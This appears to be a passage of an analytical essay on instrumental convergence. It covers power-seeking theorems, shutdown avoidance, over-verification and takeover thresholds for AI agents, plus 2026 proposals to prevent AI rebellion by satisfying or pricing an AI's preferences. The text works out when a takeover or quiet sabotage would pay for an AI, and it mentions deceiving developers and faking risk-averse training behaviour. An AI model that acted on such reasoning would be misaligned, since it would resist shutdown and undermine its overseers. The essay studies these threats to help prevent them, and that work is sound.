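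The same result follows without probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. The shutdown state gets the 4 in 6 of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other 18. Each assignment that makes shutdown best can be turned into three that make the room best, by swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any one of the room's three states.

That swap is the main idea behind the theorems, and it explains their use of the word "most". For any reward function, one can list every distinct way of assigning the same rewards to different states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if it is better in at least as many of these assignments as it is worse. This must hold for every starting reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore do not have to say how likely each goal is, although counting every assignment equally is itself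 a choice.

The 3 in 4 figure depends on the agent's patience. If the discount factor γ is 0 and the door always leads to the same state in the room, the agent compares only that state with shutdown, and each is better for half of the goals.

### The two theorems

Let F(s) be the set of options open to an agent in state s. Each option lists the discounted time the agent would spend in each state under a particular policy. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some states turns every option at s′ into an option at s. The room contains a copy of the shutdown state in this sense, because staying in one of the room's states for ever differs from staying switched off for ever only in the state's name and reward.

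The first theorem is about power:

if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward functions.

The second is about what the agent does. Write F(s, a) for the options that remain after action a:

if F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), then P(a is optimal) ≥ P(a′ is optimal) for most reward functions.

It also requires that the agent has no other way to reach the states that a and a′ lead to. Both theorems hold for any level of patience. They mean that a state with more options tends to give an agent more power, and an action that keeps more options open tends to be best.

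Exact copies are rare in complicated worlds, so Turner and colleagues add a result for very patient agents. It compares only the states, or cycles of states, where the agent could settle, and implies that the agent tends not to settle in any given state if it could stay for ever in another. Being switched off is normally a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, but after turning away the player can still reach thousands of other places to settle. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, although most of them are unrelated to Pac-Man's score.

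The result is less specific to shutdown than it seems. It equally implies that a robot tends not to stay forever on any particular spot in the middle of a room. Shutdown differs from such a spot because the robot can't pass through it on the way to somewhere else.

### From keeping options open to taking things

The theorems establish that agents tend to keep their options open, which in many models means avoiding shutdown, but not that agents tend to acquire resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any others around them. They add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

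One obstacle to proving the conjecture is that most acquisitions can wait. An agent that switches itself off loses every later option, but one that stays at its desk today and uses the wire there keeps nearly all the options that a visit to the shop would bring, because the shop will probably be open tomorrow. The paper shows that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in a single step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, buying a roll of wire that the shop would always sell or take back changes the agent's power by at most 0.01. The case for acquiring things early is much stronger when the opportunity is about to disappear, as with the last roll in the shop.

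Another obstacle is that an agent may have no use for the extra power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leaves an agent three places to settle and another leaves it only two of those three. When rewards are random, the first path gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but the second path is optimal two times out of three. An agent that wants one of the two shared places does better by going there directly than by keeping a third option it doesn't want. Gallow's errand for a quart of milk has the same structure, but Turner and colleagues' example is a proved exception within the theory.

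Proving the conjecture would require showing that the options an agent has after acquiring something contain a copy of the options it would have had without it. This is not obvious even in the workshop, where an agent that spends money on wire can do more with wire but less with money. It is more plausible for a takeover that is certain to succeed and uses up nothing.

### Agents that do not look for the best

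Real systems seldom find the best policy, and the designs in the previous section deliberately avoid looking for it. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result about power to agents that are always close to optimal. If one state gives an optimal agent clearly more power than another state does, it also gives more power to an agent that is only slightly worse than optimal.

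A more ambitious extension drops optimality altogether. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any rule that takes in a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and gives out a probability for each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B if one can rearrange any parameter that makes A the likelier choice into one that makes B likelier. If n different rearrangements always do this, and no two of the resulting parameters are the same, then

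(number of θ for which B is likelier) ≥ n × (number of θ for which A is likelier),

where the counts run over all the rearrangements of any given parameter. A rule that always picks A, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable, and the theorem has no bearing on it.

The paper's example is a Pac-Man with three possible fates: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these fates in six ways. The next table shows how often each rule makes him more likely to live than to die. The averages in the last column follow from the probabilities in the paper.

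| Decision rule | Living is likelier | Equally likely | Dying is likelier | Average chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Take the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Usually take higher utilities | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Satisficer: pick at random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |

This is the basis for Turner's argument that satisficers also tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli describe two-thirds of the assignments as favouring survival under each of these rules. For the satisficer, the correct figure is one-third, and the remaining assignments are ties. Their theorem still holds because no assignment makes the satisficer more likely to die.

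In the last column, a maximiser and a minimiser are equally likely to die over the six assignments, although they want opposite things. A Pac-Man who ignores the utilities and chooses at random is just as likely to die. Averaging over every assignment cancels the effect of how a rule uses the utilities, so the result depends only on the number of outcomes of each kind, one death and two fruits. The theorem therefore shows that we should make similar predictions about a satisficer and a maximiser if we know nothing about the goal of either. It doesn't show that a satisficer with a given goal will do as much to achieve it as a maximiser would.

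Even this depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli assume that it picks one at random, with equal probability. It could instead consider the nearest outcome first and stop as soon as one is good enough, as Simon's house buyer does. If the ghost is nearest, this satisficer dies in four of the six assignments, because the ghost is worth 10 or 5 in those four. If the desk replaces the ghost and two shopping trips replace the fruit, the same satisficer chooses the desk in four of the six assignments, so the tendency reverses.

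The general theorem applies to rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. It does not cover rules that also consider distance or how much each option acquires. Nor does it cover the quantilizers a designer would want, because the proof for quantilizers assumes a base distribution that gives every option the same probability. A base distribution modelled on people would make seizing the building very unlikely, however many ways there are to seize it.

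The result also depends on what is counted. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose that four of them were fatal and only climbing down the ladder was safe. If changing the parameter changes which first action the agent takes, most parameters lead to its death. If it changes which situation the agent is in 1,000 steps later, most parameters lead it down the ladder. Both counts are correct, but the second describes an agent that plans ahead, which is more useful and more worrying.

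Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods make agents easier to redirect in this second way. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, could not get out of the game's first room, so no change to the rewards could have made it fetch a sword from another room. An algorithm that explores more widely can learn to go wherever the rewards are. If this is right, weak systems may show no tendency to seek power because they can't carry out the necessary steps. But Turner and Tadepalli also assume that training on different rewards gives an agent correspondingly different goals, which they label as speculation. Turner has also argued that reward changes an agent during training but does not necessarily become what it pursues afterwards.

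### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad complains that the theorems support the wrong premise. Their clearest implication is that agents avoid being switched off. This tendency would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the agent was trying to do so.

A defender can reply that shutdown is only the simplest application. The second theorem covers any fork at which one side contains a copy of the other, so it would also cover a takeover if taking over left the agent with more options than leaving people in charge. Avoiding shutdown also disempowers people slightly, since they can no longer switch the agent off.

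This reply makes the theorems relevant again, but it relies on an unproved claim about takeovers. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that if any of them asked for a different topping, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the case people worry about, but he leaves the details to future work. How much an agent would have to take also depends on the threat. The paperclip agent might be able to protect its power switch by locking a cupboard, without owning the building.

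The Dreamland objection challenges the use of state counts to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the room has three states and Dreamland has 97, the best state under a random reward function will be in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. By the reasoning that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown, most agents would then enter Dreamland and stay there. Either that is true, and designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a capable agent would regard all those states as much the same, and counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

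The better reply accepts that the agent would regard the 97 states as much the same. They then count as one, and the room again holds the best state three times out of four. This correction is sensible, but it has to be applied to both sides. If the agent is also indifferent between the three states in the room, the count is one against one and no longer supports the prediction. To recover the prediction, one has to argue that most goals depend on more differences among events in the outside world than among the states of an idle computer. That seems plausible for any goal people would bother to give an AI, but it is a claim about the content of goals and needs support from something other than the number of states.

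One could also accept that most random agents would choose Dreamland but deny that this makes them safe. Nothing can disturb Dreamland in the model, but a real one would run on a computer. A patient agent that wanted to stay in it would have a reason to guard the electricity supply, much like Arbital's agent with the button.

Thorstad's remaining objection matters most for an agent with a known goal. He describes an agent that values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will switch itself off. Most ways of reassigning those values among the states would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The other assignments could be informative only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them instead.

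Thorstad applies this counting argument to himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If these values are rearranged among the four acts in every possible way, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the arrangements. That doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks that a capable agent with reasonable training similarly would not need luck to end up with decent values.

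Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, writing that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the theorems give only a starting estimate, which should then be revised using evidence about an agent's training. This is probably the best defence available, but it concedes a lot. Suppose that for every rearrangement that favours accepting shutdown, there are a million that favour avoiding it. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions about a goal would still be enough to pick out one possibility in a million. Training supplies far more information than that, but whether it is the right information depends on the training, and one can't find out by counting rearrangements.

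### What can be ranked by power

Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the idea of convergence while assuming less about the agent's goals and the world. His agent maximises expected utility over a finite series of choices, interrupted by chance events, that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

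At any point in the series, the agent can bring about a range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney counts a wider range as more power. He defines "wider" in four precise ways and calculates how often an agent with a random goal would choose the more powerful of two positions.

| What the more powerful position offers | How often the agent picks it |
|---|---|
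| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve each one in any direction | Always |
| The same as the first row, but only after swapping the names of some outcomes | At least half the time |
| The same as the second row, but only after swapping the names of some outcomes | More than half the time |

"Always" here means with probability 1. An agent that gains power in this sense can take any lottery it had before and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will therefore accept at least some small risk to gain that power. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can have roughly this effect, which gives some support to the claim that agents tend to acquire them. He calls the connection somewhat tenuous, because the assumption that resources help with every end is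 an idealisation.

The condition can't be met when an agent can already make something certain. No position can then improve on all of its lotteries in every direction, because no probability exceeds 1. An agent sure of making ten paperclips at its desk would be in this situation, but one with a 0.98 chance might not be. Tarsney's strongest result, like the main theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, therefore doesn't apply to an agent whose frugal policy can't fail.

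Most pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table, because each position offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no single score, such as an agent's average ability to bring about any given event, can rank every pair and still predict which position an agent with a random goal would prefer.

His proof uses two positions, illustrated here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. The next table gives the expected utilities for two agents, one satisfied by every outcome except one and the other satisfied by only one outcome.

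| Agent | Strikes out an outcome | Favours an outcome | Prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes | 1.00 | 0.92 | Strike out |
| Happy with one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 | Favour |

Neither position is more powerful in itself. Which one an agent with an unknown goal would choose depends on how common easily satisfied goals are, and assuming that the goal is random does not determine this.

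An agent is easy to please if many different outcomes would satisfy its goal. According to Tarsney, such an agent mainly wants power to protect itself against the few worst outcomes, whereas an agent that is hard to please wants power to make a few rare outcomes more likely. For the paperclip agent, whose goal allows either steel or brass clips, protection means spare wire and a camera, or control of the workshop if that is more reliable. A machine that had to find one particular proof would benefit more from a supercomputer, which would improve its chances of finding it.

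The difficulty of ranking positions matters less when one position gives the agent absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could do no better in any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

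He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without power, and for cases where the downsides of seeking it are too great. The paperclip agent falls under the first exception, since it already succeeds so often with wire and a camera that it would accept very little risk to get absolute power.

Tarsney also considers agents that simply dislike seeking power. If an agent's dislike might be arbitrarily strong, no choice can be predicted with certainty. He suggests that the weaker predictions may survive, since someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to love it. Designers who add an impact penalty, however, know that they have pushed the agent away from seeking power, although the effect may be weaker than they intended.

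### One goal and its many means

All these results concern what stays the same when the goal varies. To apply them to the goal of making ten paperclips, one would assign a reward of 1 to every state in which ten clips exist and 0 to every other state. Rearranging the rewards then moves the 1s to unrelated states, such as those in which somebody has painted the desk green. Each new arrangement is a different goal, not a different way of making clips. The number of ways to make clips appears only as the number of 1s, which is the same in every arrangement.

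That number does affect how much the theorems can predict. In a new version of the fork, the single state on the left is frugal, with the agent staying at its desk with the wire it has there, while the three states on the right all require a purchase. If only one of the four states satisfies the goal, that state is on the right in three of the four possible arrangements and on the left in the other. If two states satisfy it, there are six arrangements. In three of them only the right-hand side can satisfy the goal, and in the other three both sides can. If three states satisfy it, both sides can satisfy the goal in three of the four arrangements. The easier the goal is to satisfy, the more often a frugal policy and an acquisitive one both satisfy it completely, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

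The ties are exact only because the agent at this fork always reaches its destination. In the workshop, where wire can snap, the desk and the shop rarely offer exactly the same chance of success, and we can't tell which chance is higher by counting the agent's other possible goals.

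## When an agent with a limited goal has reason to stop

Counting goals can't show whether the desk or the shop gives the agent a better chance of making ten paperclips, so we have to compare the chances directly. The chances differ little, because an agent that already succeeds 99.5 times in 100 can gain at most half a percentage point. Bostrom thinks even a tiny gain is enough to keep such an agent acquiring resources indefinitely. Whether he is right depends on what the agent must give up or risk for that gain.

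### A million paperclips and a little doubt

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips would have reason to carry on after the millionth, because a reasonable AI never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. It may have miscounted, or its memories of making the clips may be false. Counting them again makes success slightly more likely, so carrying on has a higher expected utility than halting. More cameras and computers would allow a better count, and the goal does not specify how many are enough. This is over-verification, the use of ever more resources to become slightly more certain that a finished task is finished. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the same argument for an agent that has to make only ten paperclips.

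Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI's count of one million is wrong, and each recount finds and corrects nine out of ten errors. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0.

| Recounts so far | Chance that an error remains | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.0000009 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.0000000009 |

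As with the joules spent on checking in the earlier example, the gain from another recount never reaches zero. But all the recounts together can't add more than 0.001 to the AI's expected utility, because that was its initial doubt. After six recounts, nothing it could ever do would raise its expected utility by more than a billionth.

The table assumes that each recount is an independent test. If the AI's camera has a fault that makes it see one clip as two, counting again with the same camera will repeat the mistake. If the chance of such a fault is one in a million, the doubt will stay at about one in a million however often the AI recounts. The AI then has a reason to buy a different camera, so checking leads it to acquire resources. But if powerful beings were falsifying everything the AI saw and remembered, turning the Moon into computers might not help it find out. Bostrom's conclusion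 therefore holds only if more resources would reduce the AI's doubt.

Bostrom makes exceptions for AIs with a special kind of motivation and for goals that penalise very wide effects on the world, as impact penalties do. *Superintelligence 12* adds that risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should all make building infrastructure less worthwhile. One commenter on the post suggested limiting the AI's computing cycles, its energy and the area it could touch, and letting it settle for being 89 to 95 per cent certain. Another thought that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimising. That is a sensible reason to switch the machine off, but it restrains the machine only while somebody else controls the electricity.

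### After the deadline

An agent that values only the clips has no use for knowledge as such. A recount helps it only if finding an error would let it put the error right:

value of a check = P(error) × P(the check finds it) × P(the agent can still correct it).

If the last probability is zero, the check has no value. An agent whose goal was to know that it had made a million clips would still have reason to check, because checking would serve that goal directly.

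The wording of a goal can therefore matter a great deal. Gallow's agent has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and he is right that it has no reason to hoard resources on the way to the shop. But after the delivery it can still be unsure whether it bought cream by mistake or left the carton next door. Even if a delivery loses half its value with every hour of delay, a correction made a day later is still worth about one 17-millionth of a prompt delivery. The need to hurry removes the agent's reason to hoard resources only until it delivers the milk, and after that it has unlimited time to check.

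Now suppose the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes. Once the ten minutes are up, the milk either arrived in time or it didn't, and no number of computers can change that. So a goal has to be limited in time as well as in size to keep the agent from over-verifying.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. They expect it to spend extra energy making sure the car is red, and to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Both projects make sense if the car has to stay red, but if the goal is for the car to be red at noon on Friday, neither helps after that.

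A deadline does not remove an agent's reasons to acquire resources before it passes. Ten minutes may be plenty of time for a system that can copy itself to other computers in seconds, and an AI with a year to make its million clips can keep acquiring resources until the year ends. A deadline can also make seizing resources more attractive. If a delivery of wire takes a week and breaking into the warehouse takes an hour, an agent with one day left has a reason to break in that an agent with a month left would lack. Machines that the agent built to guard the clips may also keep guarding them after the deadline, unless it gave them the same deadline.

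An AI that takes seriously the possibility that it imagined a million paperclips ought also to consider that its clock may be fast and its deadline hasn't passed. If it assigns a 1 in 1,000,000 chance to having time left and a 1 in 1,000 chance to an error in the clips, another recount is worth 0.0000000009. This equals the gain from another recount after six recounts with no deadline, so the deadline makes checking a million times less valuable but not worthless.

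Even if the gain were exactly zero, the agent would have no reason to stop. It would be indifferent between switching itself off and taking over the workshop, so its behaviour would depend on how it broke ties. A tiny penalty for every joule it used would give it a reason to stop, even if it doubted the clock. Deadlines seem most useful when combined with such a penalty, because they make the remaining gains so small that a penalty too small to interfere with the work can outweigh them.

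An agent that has to make ten paperclips every year never reaches a final deadline. This seems the most dangerous wording of the goal, because the agent could take over the workshop today to protect its output for the next century. Seizing resources could also endanger next year's clips, for example by provoking people to resist. After thousands of recounts, that risk would surely be greater than the chance that the agent had miscounted this year's clips. Whether the risk is enough to deter the agent depends on how likely a seizure is to succeed.

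### What the agent has to lose

Let p₀ be the chance that the agent reaches its goal without attempting some acquisition, p₁ the chance if the attempt succeeds, and p_f the chance if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability s, it is worth making when

s · p₁ + (1 − s) · p_f > p₀, that is, when s > (p₀ − p_f) / (p₁ − p_f).

In the workshop example, somebody switches the agent off after a failed takeover, so p_f is 0. With p₀ at 0.995 and p₁ at 0.9999, the threshold is again about 0.995. The agent would be risking a 0.995 chance of achieving its goal to gain another 0.0049, so the takeover has to be about 203 times as likely to succeed as to fail before it is worthwhile.

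If the takeover has a 99 per cent chance of working, the agent goes to the shop instead. If the chance is 99.9 per cent, it attempts to take the building, because doing so gives it that same chance of getting ten clips. Somebody who watched the agent become steadily more capable would see it behave well up to 99 per cent, but this would be poor evidence about what it would do at 99.9 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on what failure would cost the agent.

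| Situation | p₀ | p₁ | p_f | Takeover pays if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire and a camera; failure means no clips | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Only the wire on the desk; failure means no clips | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.980 |
| A machine with little hope of finding a proof on its own computers | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Clips already made; they survive a failed takeover | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0 |

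The machine in the third row has a finite goal, but it should still attempt a takeover with about a 1 in 90 chance of working, because it has almost nothing to lose.

The last row describes a worse case. Once the clips exist, the agent loses nothing if it is shut down, because the clips will still exist without it. It then has a reason to attempt any takeover that has even a slim chance of letting it find and correct an error. The agent that delivers milk as soon as possible is in this position once it has delivered the milk. So the risk of failure, which strongly restrains an agent before it has finished, may not restrain it at all afterwards. If the goal has a deadline, this reason for a takeover disappears when the deadline passes, because the agent can no longer gain anything by succeeding.

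For the same reason, the yearly goal is less dangerous than it looks. An agent that has next year's clips to make always has something to lose. If a failed takeover would permanently end its production, an agent with a hundred years ahead has the same threshold of 0.995 as an agent with one year ahead, because its potential gains and losses are both a hundred times larger.

But the multiplication also increases the gain from a takeover that is almost certain to work. A takeover with a 99.99 per cent chance of working adds 0.0048 to the expected utility of the agent with one year and 0.48 to that of the agent with a hundred. An aversion to seizing buildings that subtracted 0.01 from utility would stop the first agent but not the second. A yearly target therefore restrains an agent fairly well if its takeover might fail, but poorly if the takeover is almost certain to work.

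People can also move the threshold. They can raise p₀ by providing more wire, lower s with better locks, or give the agent something it would forfeit by trying to take over, so that it would still lose something in a shutdown even after the clips are finished. Two proposals from 2026 take this last approach.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, is about AIs that want things their developers didn't intend, some of which may be very easy to provide. For example, an AI might want a high score for its work without caring whether the score affects the version of it that people use. Developers could give it the score and calculate the resulting training update, but not deploy the updated model. Mallen compares such a preference to hunger, which isn't a moral ideal but is compatible with being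 a good person, even though almost anyone would lie or steal if it were the only way to eat.

He applies this to a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which developers punish an AI called Alex whenever they catch it deceiving them for reward. The punishment makes Alex better at avoiding detection, and eventually it takes control to secure its reward. If the developers had instead given Alex a reward of 1 after every task unless they caught it undermining them, it would have had little left to gain by taking control.

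To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed benefit and a gamble. The gamble might give it a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral outcome, such as no pay. The developers would adjust the guaranteed benefit until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then provide that benefit whenever it appeared to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

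In the threshold formula, this sets p₀ at 0.99 multiplied by the AI's confidence that the developers will keep their word. Redwood Research says in nearly these terms that an AI whose unintended preferences all take few resources to satisfy should not attempt a takeover while its chance of success is below p₀. An AI that is 95 per cent confident in the developers would need a chance of success above 94 per cent. At 50 per cent confidence, slightly less than an even chance is enough. An AI may have good reason for doubt, because its developers control most of what it sees and could have trained it to believe their promises.

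The proposal also requires that the preferences really do take little to satisfy, and some only appear to. An AI might want reward as a means to long-term power. It might want to influence the model weights (the numbers that determine how a system behaves) of the copies doing the company's most important work. Or it might care about distant or future events that developers can't control. Mallen advises against satisfying a preference if doing so would make the AI much less useful, or more ambitious in ways its developers don't want.

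His hardest case is an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the easy part is satisfied, the ambitious part may determine nearly everything else the AI does. Suppose that a successful takeover gives the AI everything it wants, which we value at 1, that a failed one gives it nothing, and that it trusts the developers completely. If they provide half of what the easy part requires, cooperation is worth 0.45. If they provide 99 per cent, it is worth about 0.89. A takeover would then need about an 89 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting, instead of 45, so satisfying the easy part still makes a takeover much less attractive. It is less effective against quiet sabotage that the developers are unlikely to notice, because the AI risks little by it and its easily satisfied preferences no longer give it much reason to do the work well.

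Redwood Research says that finding out what an AI wants is currently the biggest obstacle. Mallen tried an informal version of the procedure on the language model Claude Opus 4.6. In one attempt it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in another it refused both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own, but this is very weak evidence that it had none, because a system that had preferences and thought they were unwelcome would also have a reason to deny them. Some preferences also rule out repeated trials. If an AI wants its developers to keep its weights permanently, they can't honestly test different payments, because they will either keep the weights or not.

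A satisfied AI may also stop too soon. If the prospect of reward kept it working after its code failed the tests for the tenth time, guaranteeing the reward may leave it little reason to try again. Mallen thinks further training could probably restore the effort but might also make the AI harder to satisfy. Similarly, whatever makes a paperclip-making agent less inclined to settle for the wire on the desk may also make it more interested in acquiring other resources.

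### Agents that would rather have a safe salary

Redwood's proposal needs an AI whose unintended preferences happen to be cheap. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, instead proposes training AIs so that almost anything they turn out to want becomes cheap. Developers would try to make the AI value resources according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

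where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α determines how quickly additional wealth loses its value. With α at 0.01, having $100 is worth 0.63, having $400 is worth 0.98 and having the entire universe is worth almost exactly 1. Such an AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion because the AI's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer.

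Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If it valued every additional unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion. With the function above, a very small payment is enough, even if the AI gives only a 51 per cent chance to receiving it. If c is the chance that it gets paid for cooperating, the payment has to exceed

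(1/α) · ln(c / (c − s)).

| Chance of payment, c | Chance of successful rebellion, s | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | $81 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | $394 |
| 0.501 | 0.50 | $622 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | $460 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | No payment is enough |

Forethought calculates from the second row that a one-off value of $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day, if the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. The sum is small enough that people could pay far more than the minimum, even a thousand times more, as a margin of error. It would be a problem, however, if the AI trusted human promises a thousand times less.

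The fourth row shows that even a very powerful AI can prefer the salary, as long as it trusts the people paying it slightly more than it trusts its own plan. The proposal fails in the last row, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI nearly certain of winning would probably rebel. They hope to make deals with less powerful AIs first, paying them to reveal any misaligned goals and to help with safety research.

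One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that this would remove the warning people might get from early, unsuccessful rebellions, so that the first rebellion they saw would be one they couldn't stop. The reply was that people could instead pay an AI for convincing evidence that it or others were misaligned. That would be a much better warning than an attack, but it depends on the AI accepting the offer and on people believing the evidence.

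The AI also mustn't dislike risk too much. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. With α at 0.01, the theft is worth 0.09 and cooperation 0.50. With α at 0.1, the theft is worth 0.63 and cooperation 0.51, so the AI steals. Making α much smaller is less of a problem. At one millionth, the $394 payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks a superintelligent worker could easily be worth.

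Even with diminishing returns, such an AI always prefers more resources to fewer, and takes them whenever doing so is safe and has no other downside. Diminishing returns stop it only if acquiring more has some risk or other downside that comes to outweigh the shrinking benefit. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that training in diminishing returns is also necessary to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to check a finished task. But Bostrom's agent, which recounts its paperclips, already gets diminishing returns from every recount and keeps recounting.

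The function u(w) also has an upper bound but no lower bound. An AI with this kind of utility function that valued blue paperclips and hated red ones would give up any number of blue ones to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. It might therefore want to take over to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought answers that the AI could use its pay to make a catastrophe slightly less bad, and that it would value this nearly as much as preventing one. This answer works if a few hundred dollars can achieve something the AI cares about even in the worst case. It is less convincing if the threat is a powerful enemy, because the first few hundred dollars spent against it might achieve nothing, while the last few trillion might achieve a great deal.

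Early results are mixed on whether developers can produce this kind of risk aversion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, gave language models a written description of a risk-averse character, then trained copies to behave the same way without the description. In one of their test questions, an AI with $70,000 chooses between two gambles. The first gives it an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000, and the second a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. If it doesn't win, it loses everything. An AI with α at 0.01 should take the first gamble, because at these stakes avoiding the loss is almost all that matters to it.

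The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models picked the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average across four variants of the test, which included choices made by using a tool. Models trained directly on the original format did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. On two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In all four models, the training increased a preference for immediate rewards.

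Dhoot and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues had earlier found partial generalisation from small payoffs to astronomical ones. These results are encouraging, but they concern how models answer questions. The proposal works only if the same attitude holds when an AI has a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can safely include in a test.

### One preference that is never satisfied

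Both proposals would fail if the AI had even one strong preference that people could not satisfy with what they could spare. Yudkowsky and Soares think it probably would have such a preference, and that one is enough to keep it wanting more. They add that an AI might also remain unsatisfied because it can never be certain it has achieved a goal, or because it wants to defend something until the end of time, perhaps against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now.

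Even if an AI always wants more resources, how much it would risk to get them depends on how much value they could add. Suppose that one power station satisfies nearly all of an AI's preferences, which are together worth 0.99 to it, and that it would lose everything in a failed takeover. It also has one preference that more resources always serve. If that preference could never add more than 0.01, even with the whole universe's resources, a takeover would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting. If the preference adds 0.01 for every galaxy and the AI could reach a billion of them, a chance of about one in ten million would be enough.

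Seeking certainty fits the first version, because it can raise the probability of success by no more than the doubt that remains. Defending something forever may be closer to the second. Even if the thing is worth only 1 to the AI, p₀ is low if the thing is unlikely to last until the end of time without fortifications, so the AI has much to gain by building them. A deadline would reduce that gain, since an agent that has to keep a car red only until Friday needn't prepare for later threats, such as an alien attack.

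Capping what a preference can add is thus a partial answer, and Forethought's proposal tries to install such a cap. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn each unit of resources into a fixed number of them. If it understands this and acts on it, it can't also be risk-averse in resources. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change what it wants, mislead it about what resources can do, or make it irrational. Forethought conjectures that training would mostly change what it wants, since the other two would make it perform badly elsewhere. This is plausible, but an AI could also learn to make cautious choices in training while keeping its ambitions. Forethought acknowledges that an AI that was already ambitious and deceptive would probably do this.

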